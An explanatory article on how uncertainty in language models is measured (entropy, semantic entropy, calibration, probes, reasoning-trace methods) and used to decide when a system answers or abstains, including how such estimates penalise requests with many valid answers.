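# Uses of uncertainty estimates for safety, reasoning and alignment in language models, and whether they limit creativity

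## What it means for a language model to be uncertain

Given a prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software uses those probabilities to write a reply. An uncertainty estimate is a number meant to show how unsure the model is about that reply. Engineers compute these estimates from the model's probabilities, from disagreement among several sampled answers, from the model's internal states, or by prompting the model to state its confidence. They use the estimates to decide whether to show the user a reply, whether the model should reason for longer, and which scores to trust during training. Most of these methods were developed for questions with one right answer. Many requests, such as those for a story or a list of ideas, have no single right answer, and the user may want the variety that an estimate would flag as uncertainty.

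### How a model produces text

Models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) use the example of a toy customer-service agent that chooses among four tokens with raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table below shows the tokens' probabilities at three temperatures. The last column gives the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, which the next part explains.

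| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 1.39 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.78 |

A decoder then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 this agent looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100 and denies the request in about two. The chosen token is added to the context, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again, until the reply ends. Each step depends on the earlier draws, so one unlikely token can change the rest of the text. Two common settings exclude the least probable tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities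 add up to at least p.

The raw scores are the same in all three rows of the table. According to *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), temperature changes how widely the decoder explores the distribution but doesn't change what the model has learned. If an engineer measures uncertainty by counting disagreements among samples, some of the disagreement comes from the temperature setting, so comparisons across settings mean little.

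### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, $-\log p$. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. At temperature 1, "look up order" has a surprisal of 0.65 bits and "deny request" one of 5.7. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so surprisals add:

$$s(y \mid x) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply already written. A two-token reply whose tokens had probabilities 1/2 and 1/4 has a surprisal of 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

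Entropy is the average surprisal over everything the model might have produced:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy for the four tokens at temperature 1 is 1.39 bits. It would be 2 bits if all four were equally probable and zero if one were certain.

Surprisal measures how unlikely one particular reply is, while entropy describes the whole distribution of possible replies to a prompt. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, separating scores for a question together with its answer from scores for the question alone. Entropy over complete replies can't be summed directly because there are too many possible replies. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> continuations of twenty tokens. In practice, people estimate the entropy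 from a handful of samples.

A model looks less certain than it is when it divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali". Some methods therefore use semantic entropy, which is computed over groups of answers that share a meaning.

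### Three sources of uncertainty

Grouping answers by meaning does not explain why they differ. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty, chosen partly because each calls for a different action.

The question "Who won Super Bowl XX?" is clear and has one right answer, so a model that spreads its probability over several teams has not learned the fact. This is knowledge uncertainty, and the system should abstain or look the answer up.

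The request "Name an animal that lives in the desert" is clear, but it has many correct answers, including a camel, a scorpion and a fennec fox. A model with accurate knowledge of desert animals will still spread its probability over them. If there are $N$ equally good answers and the model treats them evenly, each has probability $1/N$ and surprisal $\log N$. With eight animals, each correct answer carries 3 bits of surprisal, the same as if the model were guessing blindly among eight football teams. *Why Don't You Know?* cites earlier measurements showing that as the number of valid answers grows, the probability of the top answer falls while the total probability of all valid answers stays roughly level. This kind of uncertainty is output variability, and the right response is to give any good answer.

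Suppose a user opens a conversation with "Who commanded the army in that battle?" The uncertainty comes from input ambiguity, because the user has not named a battle, and the system should ask which one they meant.

*Why Don't You Know?* found that language models can answer unclear questions consistently, without high uncertainty scores. Its dataset holds 539 matched triplets, in which the same question appears with one valid answer, with several, and with the key context removed. Across 16 estimation methods and five models, having several valid answers inflated the uncertainty scores of correct replies. Missing context had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one reading and answered it consistently, with lower uncertainty scores than on questions they got wrong. A system that blocks only high-uncertainty replies would let many of these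 answers through. All the questions were short, factual and in English, and the main tests left out reasoning models, though a smaller check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same loss of performance.

Both sources of uncertainty can also be present at once. If a model knows no desert animals, for example, its uncertainty about the second request also comes from missing knowledge. A single uncertainty score cannot separate the two sources.

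### The older division: epistemic and aleatoric

Machine learning inherited a two-way split from statistics. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and no amount of training removes it. A fair coin is the standard case: nothing the model could learn would improve on a forecast of 50%. Kang and colleagues give the usual decomposition:

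$$H(p(y \mid x, D)) = \mathbb{E}_{w}[H(p(y \mid x, w))] + I(y; w \mid x, D)$$

Here $D$ is the training data and $w$ is one of many sets of model parameters that fit it about equally well. The first term on the right is the entropy of each model's output, averaged over the models, and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the mutual information between output and parameters, measures how much the models' predictions differ and represents epistemic uncertainty. If every model gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, the total of 1 bit is all aleatoric. If half the models give heads a 100% chance and the other half give it 0%, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

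Knowledge uncertainty is clearly epistemic, but input ambiguity is harder to classify. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies it as aleatoric, because even a perfect model cannot tell what an ambiguous prompt means. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, object that a chatbot can ask the user what they meant. For example, the answer to "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" depends on the country, so the uncertainty seems irreducible only until the user names one. Output variability is also aleatoric by the formula, since every well-trained model would spread its probability over desert animals, even though the request contains no noise and the answer carries no risk of error.

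The three sources also don't cover every case of uncertainty. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses memos about simulated paper submissions. Hidden factors decide each outcome, so the probability of acceptance given the memo is known exactly (0.860 in one example). "Will the submission be accepted?" is a clear question with one right answer, but no amount of training would let a model settle it from the memo. The sensible reply is probably to give the chance of acceptance.

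Kirchhof and colleagues go further and argue that the old definitions contradict each other. For example, a learner may have narrowed its options to two models, one certain of "yes" and one certain of "no". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the models disagree, but close to its minimum if measured by how many models remain. They also cite experiments in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, supposedly separate quantities, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. They still find the terms useful for some tasks, such as choosing which training examples to collect.

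In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the division too crude for language models and instead trace uncertainty to the input, the parameters, the token distributions and the decoding procedure. This helps engineers find where variation enters. The split into missing knowledge, output variability and input ambiguity is more useful for deciding what the system should do next, although it doesn't fully cover forecasts.

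### Calibration and discrimination

Uncertainty estimates can be good in two ways, calibration and discrimination, and can have either without the other. Calibration means that confidence matches the success rate, so about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Suppose a model answers ten questions, six of them correctly, and three methods each assign confidence to those answers.

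| Answers | Right? | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | yes | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 5–6 | yes | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 7 | no | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 8–10 | no | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Calibration error | | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The calibration error in the table is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it as the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 such pairs.

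Method A is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every answer 60% confidence and 60% of its answers are right. But all 24 pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Method B puts every pair in the right order but is badly overconfident, with 95% confidence in four wrong answers. Method C orders 12 pairs correctly, ties on 10 and reverses 2, for an AUROC of 17/24, or 0.71.

Real models can resemble method B. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families and found strong discrimination but high calibration error. This problem is easier to fix than method A's. With some labelled answers, an engineer can map B's numbers onto accurate ones, or simply block every answer that scores below 0.97. Rescaling cannot fix method A, because it gives every answer the same number. Calibration matters most when someone will read the number as a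 probability, for instance to weigh the consequences of a mistake.

### Post-training and reinforcement learning

A base model has been trained only to predict the next word, and it does not reliably follow instructions. Developers improve this through post-training, which usually begins with fine-tuning the model on examples of good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes replies, a scorer grades them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The scorer may be an automatic check, such as a test that runs the model's code, or a reward model trained on people's preferences between replies. A base model's probabilities reflect how text tends to continue, and reinforcement learning makes them also reflect what earned a high score. Yang and colleagues report evidence that training on human preferences can worsen the calibration of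 token probabilities, and that the confidence such models state in words can be more reliable than those probabilities.

### Abstention and safety refusal

Post-training also teaches models to decline requests for two different reasons. Abstention means declining because the answer would probably be wrong, while safety refusal means declining because fulfilling the request would be harmful. The literature often merges the two. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) counts both as abstention, whereas *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates refusals where the model cannot comply from those where it should not. The distinction matters to builders because an uncertainty estimate doesn't measure harm, so a model may be entirely sure of the steps for making a poison even though sharing them would be harmful.

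Abstaining for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety overlap inside the model, however. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One template asks how to find a person's phone number. In the abstention version, the target does not exist or the model has no basis for an answer. In the safety version, the target is real and sensitive. Each version has a harmless, answerable twin. The researchers measured how internal activations shift between each refused prompt and its twin. The shifts for the two types of refusal pointed in similar directions, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models (1 would mean identical directions).

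A simple classifier trained to spot safety refusals also recognised abstentions with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on abstentions recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. So the two behaviours share some internal mechanisms but are not interchangeable, and training one may disrupt the other. When Son and colleagues tuned models for safety first and abstention second, the models' general ability dropped substantially, but it was preserved when they reversed the order.

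### Spread as error and as variety

Uncertainty estimates based on disagreement treat variation between samples as a sign of a poor answer. Yang and colleagues observe that a model with only one reply to "Tell me a joke" would not meet many users' needs. For a request like that, variation is part of the model's creative range, the variety of acceptable and original outputs it can produce. High entropy can therefore indicate either an invented fact or a supply of different stories, depending on the request. The question is whether a system can act on uncertainty where errors matter without training or filtering out the variety that creative work needs.

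## Choosing an uncertainty estimate and testing it

How a system measures uncertainty partly determines whether it can act on that uncertainty without losing variety. Kang and colleagues sort the methods by what they measure and how much access to the model they need. Black-box access provides only the text of the replies, grey-box access adds token probabilities, and white-box access adds the model's internal activations, which usually requires hosting the model.

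| Family | Access needed | Cost beyond the reply itself | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Token probabilities | None | Long or unusual wording looks uncertain |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | Several more replies, plus comparisons between them | All samples give the same wrong answer |
| Semantic entropy | Text, and token probabilities in some versions | Several more replies, plus grouping by meaning | Same wrong answer throughout, or faulty grouping |
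| Stated confidence | Text only | One short extra call | High confidence in wrong answers |
| Internal-state readings | Activations | Little per question, but many need labelled training data | Poor results on unfamiliar questions |

### Sequence probability

The cheapest estimate is the surprisal of the reply, which comes straight from its token probabilities. Because surprisals add up, a long correct reply can look more uncertain than a short wrong one. Most implementations therefore divide by the number of tokens, $L$:

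$$U = -\frac{1}{L}\log p(y \mid x)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of this average. Mean token entropy instead averages the entropy of the distribution at each step, so it also accounts for the tokens the model might have chosen.

Averaging also has a drawback, because most tokens in a sentence don't carry the answer. In "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali", the average includes five predictable words, so it understates any doubt about "Kigali". Kang and colleagues describe two methods, MARS and TokenSAR, that give more weight to the tokens that matter for the answer. Weighting doesn't help when a model divides its probability among several wordings of the same answer.

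### Agreement among samples

If a model gives different answers to the same question, at least some of them are probably wrong. Methods in this family sample several replies, often ten, and compare them in pairs. The comparison usually relies on a natural language inference model, a smaller model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The simplest score is the number of distinct meanings. A finer one, the degree-matrix score, subtracts the average similarity between replies from one:

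$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}$$

Here $M$ is the number of replies and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of replies $i$ and $j$, from 0 to 1. Ten replies make 45 pairs, and comparing them takes compute on top of generating the nine extra replies.

These methods work with any model that returns text, but they can't catch an error that the model makes every time. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a small Qwen model answering a mathematics question. The sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, so the agreement score showed little uncertainty, but the model's activations lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

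### Semantic entropy, step by step

Semantic entropy combines sampling with the entropy formula. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, say ten, at a fixed temperature.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "10 cents" and "$0.10" belong together.
3. Work out each group's share of the answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares.

Suppose that six of ten answers to "Who won Super Bowl XX?" name the Chicago Bears, three name the New England Patriots and one names the San Francisco 49ers. With natural logarithms, where the unit is the nat, the semantic entropy is

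$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

Now suppose that the same model answers "Name an animal that lives in the desert" with four camels, three scorpions, two fennec foxes and one sidewinder:

$$-(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.28$$

The second request looks more uncertain, although none of its ten answers is wrong. Any cutoff strict enough to block the football answers would also block the animal answers. The degree-matrix score has the same problem. It is 0.54 for the football question and 0.70 for the animal request if answers have similarity 1 within a group and 0 across groups.

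Grouping does stop differences in wording from raising the score, as it was designed to. If all ten answers were worded differently and the engineer counted each wording separately, both requests would score $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. Differences in meaning still count after grouping, even though they are harmless in the desert request.

Different implementations give different values. The calculation above uses only counts, so it needs no token probabilities. The version in *Why Don't You Know?* takes the logarithm of each group's summed sequence probabilities and weights it by the group's share of the samples. Kang and colleagues' formula averages the groups' surprisals with equal weight. If the group probabilities equal the shares above, their formula gives 1.34 and 1.51 nats instead of 0.90 and 1.28, so a cutoff from one implementation shouldn't be used with another.

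### Stated confidence

An engineer can also send the question and answer back to the model and ask for the probability that the answer is correct. This takes one short call and works with any chat model. In a variant called P(True), the engineer asks whether the answer is correct and uses the probability of the token "True", which requires access to token probabilities.

A model's stated confidence is generated text like any other, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often the model is right. Kang and colleagues warn that the self-assessment may inherit the model's biases. Training can improve stated confidence, but without such training its quality varies widely between models.

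### Readings of internal states

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. To build one, an engineer runs the model on questions with known answers and records the hidden state (the vector of activations at one layer) after the last token. The engineer then marks each answer right or wrong and fits a single linear layer to predict the mark. Running the fitted probe takes almost no extra compute.

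The questions used to train a probe have to include some that the model gets wrong. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that such questions are becoming scarce as models improve. A probe trained only on correct answers learns to assign high confidence to every answer, including the model's wrong answers to hard questions. They therefore impair a copy of the model so that it makes mistakes on easy questions, either by adding random noise to its attention layers or by making it unlearn the training questions. They train the probe on the copy and use it on the original. With about a thousand easy questions, which the original models answered with over 90% accuracy, this method produced better-calibrated probes on two sets of hard exam questions, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, with little loss on easy ones.

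Some uncertainty estimates need no training. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model to say whether it can answer a question accurately and measures the probability of "Yes" before the model generates anything. The paper's method, Internal Confidence, averages this probability over layers and tokens, with the most weight on the last layer and the last token. It takes one pass through the question, so it needs far less computation than sampling. On the small model Phi-3-mini, its AUROC was 0.647 on trivia questions and 0.607 on science questions. Using the last layer and token alone did about equally well (0.649 and 0.613). Scores like these may be good enough for deciding when to use more computation, but they are weak as the only safeguard against wrong answers.

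A general reason to estimate uncertainty from a model's activations is that they contain at least as much information about it as the sampled answers do. Liang and colleagues explain that the hidden state determines the token probabilities, which determine the distribution over meanings, and that each step discards information. Extracting the information from activations is hard because it requires labelled examples or a good guess about what to look for.

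### Sixteen methods on matched questions

*Why Don't You Know?* compares four of these families and leaves out internal-state readings. The researchers started with 592 questions that each had a list of valid answers, and GPT-5 rewrote each one into single-answer, several-answer and unclear versions. For example, "What were the names of the two main factions in the English Civil War?" became "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Human annotators checked every version. The unclear questions were the hardest to write, and the annotators edited 218 of them and rejected 26. The researchers kept only the 539 triplets in which all three versions passed.

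The five models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched a human annotator's on at least 98% of a sample for each question type. The three versions share a topic and format, and the replies had similar lengths, so differences in the scores can be attributed mostly to the type of question.

The main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It shows how much accuracy a system gains by discarding its most uncertain answers first. One plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share discarded and takes the area $A$ under the curve:

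$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{estimate}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

The oracle discards every wrong answer before any right one. A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, discarding at random gives 0, and a negative value means the ranking is worse than random. The researchers stopped the curves once 75% of answers had been discarded, because a system that rejects nearly everything has no practical use.

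For example, suppose a model gives four answers, two of them wrong, and we discard from zero to three of them. With the oracle, the accuracy of the remaining answers is 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1. With random discarding, it stays at 1/2 on average. With an estimate that ranks the answers, from most to least uncertain, as wrong, right, wrong, right, it is 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 1. If we approximate each area by the average of its four points, the areas are 0.79 for the oracle, 0.50 for random discarding and 0.67 for the estimate, so the PRR is 0.57.

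The table gives the average PRR over the five models for seven of the sixteen methods. In the last two columns, only a request for clarification counts as a correct response to an unclear question.

| Method | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, plus unclear questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
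| Average surprisal of samples | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Degree matrix | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

On questions with one valid answer, semantic density did best. It measures how much of the sampled replies' total probability belongs to replies close in meaning to the model's main answer. Mean token entropy, which needs only one reply, did as well as semantic entropy, so for short factual questions an engineer may gain little from sampling more replies.

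When several answers were valid, the average PRR of every method fell. Semantic entropy dropped from 0.589 to 0.429, and stated confidence from 0.611 to 0.262. Results differed widely between models. Stated confidence was by far the best method for GPT-4.1 on single-answer questions, at 0.855, but fell to 0.295 when several answers were valid. For Llama-3.3-70B, stated confidence fell from 0.764 to 0.076, which is barely better than discarding answers at random.

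The problem affected two of the smaller models less. For Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy's score rose slightly, from 0.611 to 0.640. The paper suggests that a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and repeat it, whereas a larger model has learned several and spreads its probability over them. If that is right, these estimates penalise a model for having learned more good answers, and the problem won't go away as models improve. The check on newer reasoning models fits this explanation, since on GPT-5.6 the number of distinct meanings had a PRR of 0.340 for questions with one valid answer and −0.029 for questions with several.

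### Why variety raises the estimates and missing context lowers them

When a question has several good answers, they split the probability, as in the desert animals example, so correct answers score as uncertain. Their scores then overlap with those of wrong answers, so ranking by score separates the two less well. In methods that combine probability with agreement, the split distorts both measures. The split doesn't explain why stated confidence also got worse, and the paper gives no mechanism for that drop, which ranged from 0.099 on Gemma-3-12B to 0.688 on Llama-3.3-70B.

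Missing context has the opposite effect because models tend to settle on one reading of a question. When asked "When was that building constructed?", a model may pick a famous building and give its date every time, so the samples agree and the token probabilities are high. A generic answer that fits several readings can also be very probable.

The models asked for clarification on 0 to 3.5% of the unclear questions. The prompt probably contributed, since it told them to give only the answer, in one short sentence. A system whose instructions invite questions might ask more often, so builders should measure the rate with the prompt their system will use.

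### What the spread of answers cannot reveal

The theoretical explanation comes from Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*. They compare the model's distribution over answers, $p$, with the true distribution, $p^*$:

$$\text{CE}(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

The left side, the cross-entropy, is the average surprisal when answers follow $p^*$ and the model assigns them probabilities $p$. The entropy $H(p^*)$ measures how varied the true answers are. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal that arises because $p$ differs from $p^*$. Tomov and colleagues use this divergence as their measure of ignorance.

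If a question has one right answer, $H(p^*)$ is zero and ignorance equals the surprisal of the right answer. High entropy then guarantees some ignorance. For example, if there are two candidate answers and the model's entropy is at least 0.50 nats, neither answer can have a probability above about 80%, so the right one has a surprisal of at least 0.22 nats. Low entropy is a weaker guarantee of low ignorance, since the model may be confidently wrong. But if the model's average surprisal on right answers is low, it can't make confident mistakes often. These two results explain why entropy works well on factual tests.

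Both depend on there being one right answer. In the desert animals example, the answers had shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the true distribution has the same shares, the model's ignorance is zero, but if the only right answer is the one with a share of 0.1, its ignorance is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. Any formula that uses only the four shares gives the same result in both cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any distribution over $K$ answers, one possible truth makes the ignorance zero and another makes it at least $\log K$, so a better formula for the spread of answers can't solve the problem.

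Using several models doesn't solve the problem either. Disagreement between models, measured by mutual information, is highest when each model is certain of a different answer. But if all those answers are equally valid, the average of the models' predictions matches the true distribution exactly.

To test the theory, the researchers estimated true distributions by counting how often each answer appears with the question's subject in Wikipedia. For a question about an essential component of the fire triangle, heat, fuel and oxygen had 31, 32 and 25 matches, which gives shares of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They then calculated how often an estimate correctly ranked two questions by the model's ignorance, where 0.5 is chance. Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on trivia questions with one answer and 0.52 to 0.59 on MAQA\*, a set of 468 questions with several answers. The score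 for disagreement among three models fell from at least 0.85 on the trivia questions to about 0.50 on MAQA\*. Probes did slightly better on MAQA\*, at 0.56 to 0.65, but the theorems don't cover probes, so a better probe may exist.

The near-random scores need careful reading because the test counts a model as ignorant when its answers don't match the Wikipedia frequencies. A model that always answered "heat" would be counted as ignorant, even though it would never be wrong about the fire triangle. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that a model with unlimited data would approach those frequencies. *Why Don't You Know?* accepted any valid answer, and semantic entropy still had a PRR of 0.429 in that test. So the estimates are weaker at catching wrong answers when many answers are valid, but they remain useful. To do better, a system needs information beyond the spread of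 answers, such as whether the request has one right answer or many.

### Reasoning traces and the effect of length

Reasoning models write out their working in a long reasoning trace before they answer. A single uncertainty score for the whole output doesn't show which step was doubtful. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) developed a way to locate uncertainty in the trace and describe its type.

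U-Lens needs no labelled answers or extra samples. It starts with lists of words that express doubt or certainty, sorted into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. A linear approximation of the model's later layers links each word to a direction in the activations of a middle layer. For each category, U-Lens subtracts the average direction of the certainty words from that of the doubt words. It then adjusts the four resulting directions to be at right angles to each other. Projecting each token's activations onto these directions shows which kind of doubt appears where.

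In one example, Qwen3.5 answers the question "Was Hamlet left-handed, and did he love Ophelia?" The map shows incompleteness at the statement that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness, and conflicting evidence in the passage weighing his love against his cruelty. Adding a category's direction to the activations made models hesitate even on simple questions, which suggests that the directions affect behaviour.

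Braun and colleagues score a whole trace by multiplying the mean token entropy by the strength of the doubt directions at the marker that ends the reasoning. They tested the score on three open models with 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, and compared it with twelve other estimates, including the number of tokens generated.

Wrong answers tend to come with longer traces, and length alone predicted errors about as well as several elaborate methods. Length is therefore a confounder, because an estimate may appear to detect doubt when it mostly reflects how much the model wrote. To control for length, the researchers sorted the outputs into ten groups of similar length, computed AUROC within each group and averaged the results.

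| Estimate | What it needs | AUROC | AUROC at similar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output length | One output | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Mean token entropy | Token probabilities | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| TokUR (effect of small changes to the weights) | Five extra passes | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | Ten sampled answers | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| U-Lens | Activations and token probabilities | 0.71 | 0.69 |

When length was controlled, output length performed close to chance and TokUR lost much of its advantage. Semantic entropy performed about as well as mean token entropy, even though it uses ten samples. U-Lens performed best on all three models, beating the next best method by 1.9 to 4.7 percentage points.

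Length can still be a useful signal, and measuring it takes almost no compute. But it may stop working if a developer changes the prompt or limits the length of the reasoning. Controlling for length also shows whether an estimate that takes more compute adds any information.

U-Lens does not solve the desert-animal problem, because none of its four categories covers requests with many good answers, and all four benchmarks have definite right answers. The evidence that the categories identify the true source of doubt comes mainly from examples and from the experiments that altered activations. Running U-Lens on matched questions like those in *Why Don't You Know?* would be a natural next test.

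### Checks to run before relying on an estimate

Published rankings of methods depend on the model, the questions and the grading, so a builder has to test an estimate on the system that will use it.

1. Decide what the estimate should predict and how to grade it. Liang and colleagues separate the target (such as correctness, or faithfulness to a supplied document), the criterion for meeting it and the metric. If the criterion is an exact match, "$0.10" counts as wrong when the reference answer is "10 cents", and a sound estimate looks bad. If a model does the grading, check a sample by hand.

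2. Test factual, open-ended and unclear requests separately, in roughly the proportions that users send them. Then compare the scores of good answers across the types. If good answers to open-ended requests score like wrong answers to factual ones, a single cutoff will block both.

3. Look at the wrong answers with the lowest uncertainty. AUROC and PRR summarise the whole ranking and can hide a small group of confident mistakes, which are the ones a filter will let through.

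4. Compare the estimate with output length and mean token entropy, both overall and among outputs of similar length. An estimate that needs ten samples should beat both by enough to justify its cost.

5. Repeat the measurement with the temperature, number of samples and grouping method that the live system will use. Small samples are noisy. If one of the six matching answers in the Super Bowl example had named a fourth team, the semantic entropy would have risen from 0.90 to 1.17 nats.

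6. For a probe, count the wrong answers in the training set and test it on a subject that the set leaves out. Do the same for any other estimate fitted to labelled answers.

7. If people will read the score as a probability, check its calibration for each type of request. A good PRR shows only that the order is right, and a cutoff chosen on factual questions may block far more open-ended answers than intended.

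## Deciding when to answer and when to abstain

A good uncertainty estimate ranks a model's answers from most to least reliable. A system also needs a cutoff on that ranking, below which it abstains, and the right cutoff depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and an abstention earns 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

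$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p) \cdot 3 = 4p - 3$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.75, so the system should abstain below that level. More generally, let a right answer be worth $r$, let a wrong one cost $c$, and let abstaining be worth $a$. Answering is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{a + c}{r + c}$$

Abstaining often carries a penalty too. If every abstention sends the user to a human adviser, with a penalty of 0.2 points, then $a = -0.2$ and the threshold falls to 2.8/4, or 0.70. A quiz app and a service that gives drug doses could use the same model with very different thresholds, because $c$ differs so much between them.

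The formula only works if $p$ is calibrated. Method B in the earlier calibration example gave its wrong answers 95% confidence, so a system with a threshold of 0.75 would give all of them. $p$ is the chance that the reply is right, which can differ from the share of samples that agree with it. In the desert-animal example, "a camel" made up 0.4 of the samples but is certainly a correct answer, so a system that used 0.4 as $p$ would abstain on a question it was sure to get right.

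### Accuracy-rejection curves

An engineer who doubts the calibration can choose the cutoff from labelled answers instead. Here are ten toy answers, sorted by confidence:

| Confidence | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Plotting the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected gives an accuracy-rejection curve, the curve behind the prediction rejection ratio. For the toy answers, with accuracy rounded to the nearest 5%, it looks like this:

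```
accuracy
  100% |                               *    *    *    *
   95% |
   90% |
   85% |                *    *
   80% |                          *
   75% |           *
   70% |
   65% |      *
   60% | *
       +--------------------------------------------------
         0   10   20   30   40   50   60   70   80   90
                  share of answers rejected (%)
```

The curve dips in the middle because the system rejects two right answers before it rejects the wrong one with confidence 0.70. The next table gives the scores of three cutoffs under different penalties.

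| Cutoff | Answers given | Accuracy | Score if a wrong answer costs 0 | Costs 1 | Costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 60% | 6 | 2 | −6 |
| 0.50 | 7 | 86% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The formula's cutoff scores highest both when a wrong answer loses 3 points (0.75) and when it loses 1 point (0.50). When wrong answers carry no penalty, abstaining never helps. Ten answers are far too few for a real decision, since a model that is right half the time still gets four out of four once in sixteen tries.

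### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They attribute such errors to pretraining, the stage in which a base model learns to predict text, and to how developers grade models afterwards.

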